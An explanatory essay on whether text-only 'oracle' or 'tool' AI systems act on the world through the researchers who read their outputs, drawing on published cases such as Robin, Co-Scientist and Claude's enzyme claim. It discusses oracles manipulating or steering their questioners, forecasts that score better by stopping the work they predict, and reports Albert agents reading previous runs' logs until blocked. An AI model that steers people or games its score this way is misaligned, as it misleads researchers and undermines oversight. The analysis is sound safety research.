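# Whether a purely theoretical AI assistant acts on the world through the researchers who use its outputs

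## What is a purely theoretical AI assistant, and why might it seem unable to act?

A purely theoretical AI assistant is an artificial intelligence system that only produces text, numbers or proofs for people to read. It does not itself run experiments, move robot arms or send orders to suppliers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have long discussed such systems, mostly under the names "oracle" and "tool AI". These systems are attractive because people might get the benefit of a very capable machine while taking every action themselves. The difficulty is that people act because of the output they read.

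Suppose a laboratory is working on an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The enzyme falls apart above 50 °C, and the group wants it to survive 65 °C. A researcher describes the problem to the assistant, which writes back suggesting that she replace the amino acid at one position with proline, hold the new variant at 65 °C for an hour, and measure how much activity remains. She finds this plausible and orders the DNA. A technician grows the bacteria and purifies the protein, and eight days later puts a tube of it in a heating block. People did all the physical work, but the assistant's suggestion led them to make the variant and put off the next idea on their list for eight days.

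The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a medical example. Developers train a system on chemical structures labelled by whether each one turned out to be a useful drug in humans. The system classifies new structures as useful or not useful. Doctors run the trials and decide whether any patient gets the drug.

How much a person has to do before an output has a physical effect depends on the kind of output. An experiment proposal is the closest to lab work because it already names the materials, steps and measurement, so people only have to approve it, fund it and carry it out. Advice is less detailed, but following "Stop using this assay, it is too noisy" requires no equipment. Its only physical effect may be that nobody runs an experiment, which makes the advice easy to follow and hard to trace afterwards.

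A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities for statements about the world, such as a 20% chance that the proline variant keeps half its activity at 65 °C. That prediction doesn't specify an action, so it changes nothing until a reader with an aim makes a choice. However, *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, lists influence through predictions among the dangers of such systems.

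Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn (2011) discussed a bare predictor by email. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pictured it as two lines of code, one that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and one that prints it. Tallinn, a programmer, replied that such a system is unstable because anyone can attach a trivial "master" program to it. Without any change to the predictor's code, for example, a master program could keep querying the predictor for which packets to send to the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere, and send them. With a theoretical assistant, people take the place of the master program, and most of the argument for the assistant's safety depends on what those people do.

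A proof needs the most help to change the physical world, because someone has to check it and then an engineer has to build something that relies on the theorem. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers the extreme case of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It says that people might be able to build such a system safely, but adds that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

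### Oracles and tools

"Oracle" is the older name, and LessWrong credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". On this definition, answering a question is an act, and the only one available to the system. The paper therefore treats an oracle as something to guard, and discusses physical confinement (known in the field as boxing), the chance that the oracle manipulates the people who question it, and which questions are safe to ask.

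Karnofsky wrote *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) after people repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. One of his objections was that the Institute's case assumed a powerful AI would be an agent with goals in the world. His counterexample was Google Maps, which, as he had told Tallinn the year before, "doesn't drive your car". The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no overall quantity to maximize, so tricking anybody would serve no purpose.

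Karnofsky then explained the difference in two steps. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a user, explaining what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would cause, and which other actions also score well. He believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and so could replace the second step without changing the first. In the enzyme laboratory, P is activity at 65 °C, A is making the proline variant, D is whatever data the assistant has about proteins, and the summary is the paragraph on the screen.

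Karnofsky said his tool was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents in a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no wants. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses the word more broadly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle could be a tool without agency or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. In this sense, "oracle" describes a machine's output, regardless of how the machine produces it.

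### The case for safety

This hope is reasonable because a system without actuators (the motors, valves and network connections through which a program changes things) cannot carry out its own bad ideas. Each physical step passes through a person who can refuse, ask for alternatives or try a smaller test first. Karnofsky gave this a lot of weight because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute switched on an all-powerful AI with a supposedly "Friendly" goal, even if a hundred highly intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument for it. A tool would let people inspect the reasoning and find mistakes while they were small. If more data would improve an answer, the tool would suggest that the user collect them and give the reasons.

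In this picture, the assistant also has no project of its own, whereas a human colleague who proposes an experiment may want a publication or a way to justify buying a new instrument. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in how it displays its results. He wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something was a category error.

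Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying a rule that advanced AIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", while a rule limiting an agent's impact would be blurry from the start. He also thought a rogue employee would find it easier to remove an existing agent's restraints than to turn an oracle into an agent. Byrnes had low confidence in these arguments, and he assumed that somebody had already built an oracle that answers honestly. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

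One reader of that post objected that pixels also change "the synaptic firings of the person reading the monitor". The machine's effects therefore continue beyond the screen. The rule is still useful, because a machine that can only light up a screen is more limited than one with a bank account.

The better a person understands what she is approving, the more protection she provides. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says that his example of driving directions is probably fine, but that people might follow big and complicated plans without understanding them, and that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from such plans. The enzyme researcher can judge a suggested proline more easily than a forty-step synthesis that rests on chemistry she has never seen. Gwern expects users to check less anyway as they come to trust a system that is usually right.

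In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a safe tool than for a safe agent. He added that he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential". So the dispute was over how much safer a tool is than an agent, and whether it remains safer once the system becomes very capable.

A separate worry is that nobody will leave the assistant as it is. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator, said that he habitually writes something that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Gwern argues that competition pushes the same way, because the slow human step becomes the bottleneck. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims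 that AI companies are deliberately training their systems to be agents because customers want agents. These are good reasons to doubt that people will keep to text-only systems, but they don't show that a text-only system acts. The same page also claims that as training makes AIs more effective, they tend to become more driven, whether or not their engineers wanted docile tools. This claim would apply even to a text-only system.

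### Influence and steering

A system's output interface is what it can output and to whom. The enzyme assistant outputs text to a few researchers. A system's objective is the criterion that selects its outputs, either in training, when developers reward some outputs over others, or when the system runs and ranks candidates.

Even Google Maps has an objective in this thin sense. Tallinn raised the point in 2011, with the example of an oracle that maximizes the probability that its answer is true. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in an earlier essay, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes: an AI needs "goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought it didn't address the analogy to ordinary software. He has a point, since a route-finder needs some criterion for a good route, but that doesn't imply it has any preference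 about where people drive.

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the outcomes they will bring about, whatever hardware it has. A system that produces only text is therefore an agent if it chooses that text for what it will lead readers to do, while a welding robot that only replays a recorded motion is not an agent.

Influence is any effect an output has on the world, whether or not the objective favoured the output for that effect. Steering is influence that arises because the objective selects outputs for their effects.

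Suppose the enzyme assistant ranks possible mutations by predicted activity at 65 °C and prints the top one in a fixed format. The laboratory then spends eight days making the variant. The assistant has influenced the laboratory's work, and eight days is a fair amount of time for a small group. But the ranking doesn't take into account how the researchers will react, so the assistant would have printed the same output even if they were certain to throw it away.

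The assistant could instead draft twenty proposals, estimate how likely the group is to run each one, and print the one with the highest estimate. It might still print the same proline swap, but its choice would depend on how it expects the researchers to respond. It would print a worse experiment if a more attractive description made the group more likely to run it. The assistant would therefore be steering the researchers, and nobody could detect this by looking at the output interface, which would be unchanged.

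Participants in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* made a similar distinction. Someone had imagined a system told to get rid of a patient's disease as cheaply as possible. The system issues a terrifying report of imminent death, and the patient kills himself in despair, which removes the disease at no cost. A participant replied that this system has an agent's architecture, and that a tool would tend to search for an answer separately from choosing how to present it.

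The assistant is not completely separate from action, because even the well-behaved assistant picks its mutation for what the protein would do once somebody made it. Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky later debated whether searching for effective plans is dangerous regardless of who carries them out.

Influence without steering can also be large. Gwern points out that Google Maps is an example. When many drivers follow its directions, the traffic itself changes. Because the program works out the best trip for each driver separately, the combined result can be worse for everyone in the area, an effect related to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows the whole network down. Critics regularly blame navigation apps for this in Los Angeles. This can happen without the software selecting any route in order to flood a side street. Without steering, though, the harm is not aimed at anything, and the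 answers a person checks have not been selected to get past her.

This raises two questions. The first is how often researchers carry out what an assistant proposes, and how closely they check it beforehand. If they mostly ignore its proposals, even an assistant that uses them to steer research has little influence. The second is what makes such a system narrow. Byrnes's rule about pixels defines narrowness by the output interface. Scientist AI, a more recent proposal for a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own, defines it by the objective. The two enzyme assistants share an interface and differ only in their objectives.

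## Do researchers carry out what AI systems propose?

Researchers do carry out what AI systems propose in the cases that AI developers have published. Biologists have tested drugs, protein designs and a stretch of viral DNA because an AI system picked them out. Most of these biologists worked with the system's developers and had set out to test its proposals, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether researchers in an ordinary laboratory, with their own ideas to test, would act on an AI system's output.

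Researchers can also run an experiment after an AI system proposes it, but not because of the proposal. The group in the plastic example may already have planned to make the proline variant, in which case the assistant at most changed the order of the work. It therefore helps to ask whether somebody would have run the experiment anyway. Even if that laboratory would not have, another might have done so, because an AI system can give one group an idea that another group tested last year.

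The systems below are not purely theoretical assistants. Most search papers or databases, and some run analysis code. But they depend on people for all laboratory work, which is the step that matters for this question.

### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that does much of the intellectual work in a drug search. Given the name of a disease, Robin reads the literature, proposes ways of modelling the disease in a dish, and then proposes drugs to try. People run the experiment and upload the data, which Robin analyses before proposing another round. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

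Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the ten in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked mechanism involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows fragments shed by the light-sensing cells. A drug that made this layer swallow more might help patients. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on this idea and listed 30 existing drugs, which the language model also ranked.

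FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five, but they fed the cells fluorescent beads instead of the fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to get. One of the five, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. Robin then recommended measuring how this compound changes gene activity, which the scientists did. It also proposed more drugs, and they tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

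Robin estimated the effect of ripasudil at 7.5-fold, while a human analyst estimated it at 1.75-fold. Robin uses its analysis of one round of data to propose the next experiments, so a laboratory that relied on that analysis alone would plan them around an effect about four times as large as the human analyst's estimate.

The control cells in these experiments received only the solvent, so the comparison can show whether a drug has an effect, but not whether Robin's choice of drugs was better than somebody else's. Testing that would require a second set of drugs, picked by a pharmacologist or at random and tested in the same way.

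FutureHouse almost certainly would not have run these experiments without Robin's proposals, since it ran them as a proof of concept for Robin. It is less clear whether others in the field would have. Robin's literature search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 improves swallowing in cells from human donors, so the first hit mostly confirmed a known effect. Ripasudil belongs to the same class of drugs, and a specialist who had read that paper could have thought of trying it.

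Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. They also note that such ideas can go unused for a long time. By their count, 22 years passed between the key insight about ketamine and its new medical use. If ripasudil would otherwise have gone untested for that long, Robin brought the experiment forward by many years, which is a real influence even if someone would eventually have run it anyway.

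### Co-Scientist's three problems

Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on Gemini models, takes a research goal in plain language and returns ranked hypotheses. Several agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions, generate ideas, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests of the system's proposals on three problems. The co-authors include scientists from Stanford and Imperial College London whose research the system was working on.

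The first problem was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the team showed oncologists its 30 top-ranked leukaemia candidates. The oncologists chose five by their own criteria, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways at once. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

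One of those three, binimetinib, had already been through a phase II trial in leukaemia patients, where it did little for people who had already had a lot of treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the experiment in the dish didn't test that different proposal. It showed that binimetinib acts on leukaemia cells, and other researchers had already thought this likely enough to try the drug in patients.

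The team then asked for drugs with no previous evidence against this leukaemia. The system received no expert feedback while it worked, although experts again picked the three drugs to test from its ranking. One of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. Halving the cells' viability took 10 nanomolar of KIRA6 in the most sensitive leukaemia cell line and 180 in a control line of non-leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues stress this 18-fold gap. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the control cells at lower doses than it would take to halve the viability of those two lines.

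KIRA6 is still the leukaemia drug most likely to have been tested because of the system. In this disease, other groups had already studied the protein that KIRA6 blocks, but Co-Scientist found no earlier work with KIRA6 itself.

The team also tested seven drug combinations that the system proposed. Five consistently had a stronger combined effect than expected in one leukaemia cell line, and three did in another, but only two did in both. There are so many possible combinations that it is hard to say which of these a human team would have tried, and hard for a reader to question the system's proposals.

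For the second problem, liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's top-ranked targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, without poisoning the tissue. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

The FutureHouse scientists took the first five names on their list, so the system's ranking determined what they tested. The oncologists chose freely among 30, and their own knowledge mattered more, but they were still choosing from the system's shortlist.

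For the third problem, researchers asked Co-Scientist how a certain kind of mobile DNA spreads between very different bacteria. Their group had already found, but not yet published, that this DNA uses the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked this hypothesis first. That is impressive, and it may make the researchers more willing to follow the system's next suggestion. But they had finished their experiments before they asked, so Co-Scientist's answer cannot have caused that work.

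### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026 a similar match between an AI system's finding and a laboratory's unpublished work led to a public dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its Claude models had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and poorly understood reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

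Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems down to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside one enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had already described the enzyme, so the claim of novelty depends on the repeats and a neighbouring protein.

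Anthropic's scientists tested this lead in the lab and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They don't yet know what the system does, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. This is the case here in which the software made most of the choices. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents decided for themselves which leads to pursue, while human scientists carried out all the experiments.

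Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude made the discovery alone. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work.

In *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, The Insider's Russian summary of the same reporting, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He also says that the group used the same 2022 dataset that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained on them.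 The company replied that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team cannot access them.

If Mestre's dates are right, the field would have learned about these RNAs without Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anthropic's own scientists, though, probably worked on this enzyme only because Claude picked it. The company set up their laboratory in the spring of 2026 to follow leads from Claude.

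The dispute also raises the possibility that an AI system can influence research regardless of how good its own ideas are. If Claude had learned of the enzymes from Mestre's drafts, it would have carried one laboratory's unpublished idea to another without either group knowing. Anthropic denies this, and outsiders can't check from the public statements. Mestre has begun winding up the projects he ran with Claude and is moving to other models.

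### Many proposals, few experiments

The published cases give a poor idea of how often researchers accept a proposal, because they include little about the proposals that nobody tested. Robin also produced hypotheses for ten other diseases, but all the laboratory work in the paper is on macular degeneration. Gottweis and colleagues count 203 research goals that people had entered into Co-Scientist by February 2025, and describe laboratory tests for three problems. The other users may or may not have acted on the proposals they received.

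Researchers will never test most AI proposals, whatever their merits. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that AI systems have generated millions of candidate crystal structures, while trying to make a single material can take months. They want scientists to record every AI-generated hypothesis in a central register before anyone tests it. The register would show how many hypotheses AI systems generated for each success, and how many failed tests went unpublished.

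A low acceptance rate doesn't imply little influence, however. FutureHouse tested only one in six of the drugs on Robin's first list, but every drug it tested in that round came from the list. The better measure of influence is the share of experiments that a laboratory wouldn't have run without the system, and none of these papers reports that.

The tests in these cases were also cheap by the standards of drug research. Scientists tested drugs they could buy on cultured cells or small pieces of tissue, and FutureHouse swapped in beads that were easier to get. Gottweis and colleagues call their leukaemia tests a quick check before anyone commits to more expensive work. These cases suggest that researchers will spend some weeks on an AI system's suggestion, but leave open whether they would spend five years on one or run a clinical trial of it. That decision would presumably depend more on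 how the idea looks on paper, which can differ a good deal from how it turns out.

Protein design comes closest to the plastic example, because the system's output is the thing to be made. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to stick to chosen targets, and some of the strongest stuck several times more tightly than the best published design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but Anthropic reported the results itself. The comparison with published designs gives some idea of what people had managed without Claude.

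In an older study, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) directly compared a model's selections with those of chemists. They trained the model on chemists' unpublished failures and had it select conditions for making new crystals. Bisht and colleagues, who use the study to show how much the published literature leaves out, report that the model's selections did better than those of experienced chemists. The comparison addresses both questions that the drug papers leave open, namely what researchers would have tried without the model and how much the model's selections improved the results.

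### Effects on whole fields

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Hao and colleagues used 41.3 million research papers to study whether AI changes what a field as a whole works on, which even a complete record of single cases wouldn't show. As Bisht and colleagues report the results, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists collectively study shrinks by 4.63% with AI adoption, and engagement between scientists falls by 22%.

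These associations could arise without AI changing anyone's choice of topic. Large, well-funded laboratories may publish more and also adopt new tools early. Topics with plenty of data attract AI users, and may already have been getting crowded. Following the same scientists before and after they start using AI would only partly solve the problem, because a scientist may start using AI when she moves to a topic where it is useful.

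Bisht and colleagues nevertheless attribute the narrowing to AI. They argue that AI tools need large datasets and a number to optimise, so researchers who have such a tool look for problems that have both. Their main example is the search for solid materials for batteries. An AI system can generate materials with whatever property a researcher specifies. Conductivity is easy to specify, but ease of manufacture may matter more and is harder to quantify.

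This is plausible, but the researcher in this story picks her problem before the system has produced anything, so no output influences her choice. A microscope can change a field in the same way, since people tend to study what they can see with it. The study's measure of AI use is also broad. It includes a scientist who uses AI to sort images, although no system has proposed an experiment to her. So Hao and colleagues' figures can't show how far fields follow AI proposals, even if every association in them is causal.

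AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, allows a cleaner comparison. In July 2021 its developers released predictions for nearly all human proteins at once. Experimenters had already worked out the shapes of some of these proteins, so those predictions added little. For others, the prediction was the first detailed picture anyone had. If interest in the second group changed after the release and interest in the first didn't, the predictions would be a likely cause. Comparing biologists who use AlphaFold with those who don't would give much weaker evidence, because the users may have differed from the non-users from the start.

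The direction of such an effect isn't obvious in advance. A structural biologist might drop a protein because a good prediction of its structure already exists, or she might start on one that used to be too difficult, now that a prediction makes the work feasible. In either case, a prediction that came without any recommendation would have changed what she works on.

Fields could also narrow because different AI systems make similar suggestions. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science and found that the answers converged. They suspect the cause is a stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, which would favour familiar ideas. If they are right, laboratories that consult rival systems could end up with much the same hypotheses. But similar proposals narrow a field only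 to the extent that researchers act on them, which the experiment didn't examine.

### What people are able to carry out

A researcher who accepts a proposal still has to make it work, and good written advice may not be enough. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a sequence of standard biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

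If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages come to four and five people. With so few finishers, the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit or a slight disadvantage. It does show that the models of that time didn't enable most beginners to do the work. Newer models may guide novices better, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

Part of the reason may be that laboratory skill is hard to write down. Bisht and colleagues list details that experienced researchers know but rarely publish, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which published procedures need an unpublished adjustment. A model trained on published papers has mostly been trained without these details. Robin also produces only an outline of an experiment, which FutureHouse's scientists had to turn into a procedure they could follow.

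Whether an AI system's output leads to action depends a lot on who reads it. A well-equipped laboratory can run an experiment within a week based on a proposal that a beginner may be unable to use. This offers some protection, since the people who can carry out a difficult proposal are often also the best able to see its flaws.

In an automated laboratory, the software sends its choice of experiment straight to the instruments, so no researcher has to be persuaded, and none is there to swap the beads or question a pointless step. Such a system is no longer a theoretical assistant, because its outputs now control the instruments directly. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a simulated version that ARIA, a British research funding agency, built. One part of Albert chooses the next experiment, and another carries it out under instructions to follow the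 plan and not invent its own. ARIA put Albert into five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. With GPT-5.5 it found all five laws of the chemistry world, but in ecology, physics and genetics neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. In early runs, the agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the laws from new experiments, until ARIA blocked their access. Albert's instruments were all simulated, and Anthropic's scientists still do their laboratory work by hand, although Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment.

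## Can a prediction change the research it is about, and does the predictor gain by that?

A prediction can change the research it is about when somebody reads it before deciding what to do. A laboratory that reads a forecast of a 2% chance of success will probably spend its money elsewhere, and the project will then fail for lack of money. Whether the predictor gains from this depends on how its developers score it. The usual scores for probability forecasts are better, on average, when the outcome is easier to predict, and the failure of a project that nobody works on is among the easiest outcomes to predict.

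In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give his reason in *Performative Prediction*: people act on any forecast that comes with enough authority, and their actions change the outcome. A weather forecast has no such effect on tomorrow's weather. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

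Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that a forecaster can in principle account for the effect of announcing a forecast and still publish a correct one. In machine learning, the standard theory assumes that a model's outputs leave the data unchanged. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020. They call a prediction performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

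### Fixed points

When somebody announces that an event has probability p, the reaction function f gives the event's true probability after the announcement, f(p). If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same for every p. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after the announcement, so that f(p) = p.

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, so the model looks wrong even though its warning was useful.

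A graph is enough to show Simon's argument that a correct forecast exists. The horizontal axis is the forecast p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the resulting probability f(p). A correct forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so it lies on the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because a probability can't be below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

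People's decisions do change abruptly, though. Suppose a predictor forecasts the chance that a batch of bacterial cultures will become contaminated. If the forecast is 30% or more, the technician switches to a slower, cleaner procedure, and the true chance falls to 5%. If the forecast is below 30%, she carries on as usual and the true chance is 50%, so no forecast can be correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a predictor can still be right on average if it is allowed to randomise. In the contamination example, it could announce 29.9% for five batches in nine and 30% for the other four. About 30% of all batches would then go bad, although the true chance for any single batch would be either 50% or 5%. The result holds for any reaction function, even a discontinuous one, and the paper gives an efficient way to find such a predictor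 from data. Perdomo also shows that a predictor can be right on average in this sense and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

A question can also have several correct answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, the startup attracts little money and effort, and 10% is correct. If it announces 90%, the startup attracts plenty of both, and 90% is correct. An answer of 80% is also correct, though only precariously. All three answers are honest, so honesty can't determine which one the oracle should give. Heitzig concludes that we should worry about the choice between answers rather than about influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

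### A forecast that stops the work

Suppose the enzyme group from the plastic example applies for two more years of funding. Its laboratory funds a project only if a predictor gives it at least a 30% chance of success. With the funding, the group has a 60% chance of finding a variant that survives 65 °C. Without it, the chance is 2%, because a student might still find one in her spare time.

This reaction function has two fixed points, 60% and 2%. The laboratory pays if the predictor announces 60% and refuses if it announces 2%, and either prediction is correct once announced.

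Which one a predictor gives depends on its score. A common choice is quadratic loss, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. Quadratic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. At a fixed point the event happens with probability p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

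The expected loss is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 if the laboratory funds the project and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 if it doesn't. A forecast of 2% gives the lowest expected loss, so a predictor that minimises the loss it actually incurs will announce 2%. This stops the work and cuts the expected loss to about a twelfth of its value at 60%.

The predictor's track record wouldn't reveal the problem. Across a hundred such projects, the laboratory would see about two successes, as forecast. If the predictor had announced 60% each time, there would have been about sixty successes, also as forecast, but the laboratory will never see those. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a situation to an echo chamber, because the data that arrive after people start using a model give them no reason to doubt it.

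The score favours certainty rather than failure. If funding raised the chance of success to 99%, the expected loss with funding would be 0.0099, and the same predictor would announce 99%. But in this laboratory a project needs better than a 98% chance before the score favours funding it, and hardly any worthwhile research is that likely to succeed. If funding depended on such a predictor, the laboratory would be left with its most routine projects. Another scoring rule wouldn't remove the preference. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give better expected scores when the underlying probabilities are more extreme.

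Sometimes the forecast that scores best is also good for the laboratory. In the contamination example, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 30%. That is six times the resulting contamination rate, but it is the lowest forecast that makes the technician change her procedure, which reduces contamination from 50% to 5%. In other cases the score doesn't reflect what people care about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The reaction function in this example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under quadratic loss, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, although a forecast of 90% will probably ruin the bank.

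The funding example works only if the laboratory misreads the 2% as a fact about the enzyme, when it is mostly a forecast of the laboratory's own decision. A researcher who asked why the number was so low, and learned that it assumed nobody would pay for the work, would ignore it. She could also ask for separate forecasts with and without funding, though these create their own incentive problem. The misreading is more likely when a single number combines many considerations, because readers can't easily tell how much of it reflects their own expected reaction.

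### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

In the funding example the best-scoring forecast was at least correct. It need not be. Suppose the forecast affects morale rather than money, so that every extra 10 points in the forecast add 2 points to the chance of success:

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.2p.

The only fixed point is 0.45. The expected quadratic loss of announcing p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.36 − 0.52p + 0.6p²,

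which is lowest at p = 0.52/1.2, or about 0.433. Announcing 0.433 brings about a true probability of about 0.447. So the forecast with the best score is slightly too pessimistic.

The reason is easier to see if we write the same loss as a sum:

expected loss = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) is the outcome's uncertainty, and (p − f(p))² is the forecast's error. Moving the forecast from 0.45 to 0.433 reduces the uncertainty by 0.00034 and adds an error of 0.00018, so their sum falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a similar distinction for machine learning in general between learning, where a model lowers its loss by fitting the world as it is, and steering, where it lowers its loss by changing the world.

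An error of just over one percentage point is too small for anyone to notice, but it grows with the forecast's influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves the general case in which the truth moves a fraction α of the way from an original probability q towards the forecast. For α below one half, and with no penalty for misreporting, quadratic loss is lowest at

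p = q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. The table applies this to a project whose honest forecast is 45%. Its last row comes directly from the loss, because the formula breaks down there.

| Influence (α) | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 35% | 41% |
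| 0.5 | 45% | 0% | 22.5% |

With an influence of one half, a forecast of 0% scores best, even though the project still has a better than one in five chance of success. When the honest forecast is above 50%, the best-scoring forecast is higher than the honest one.

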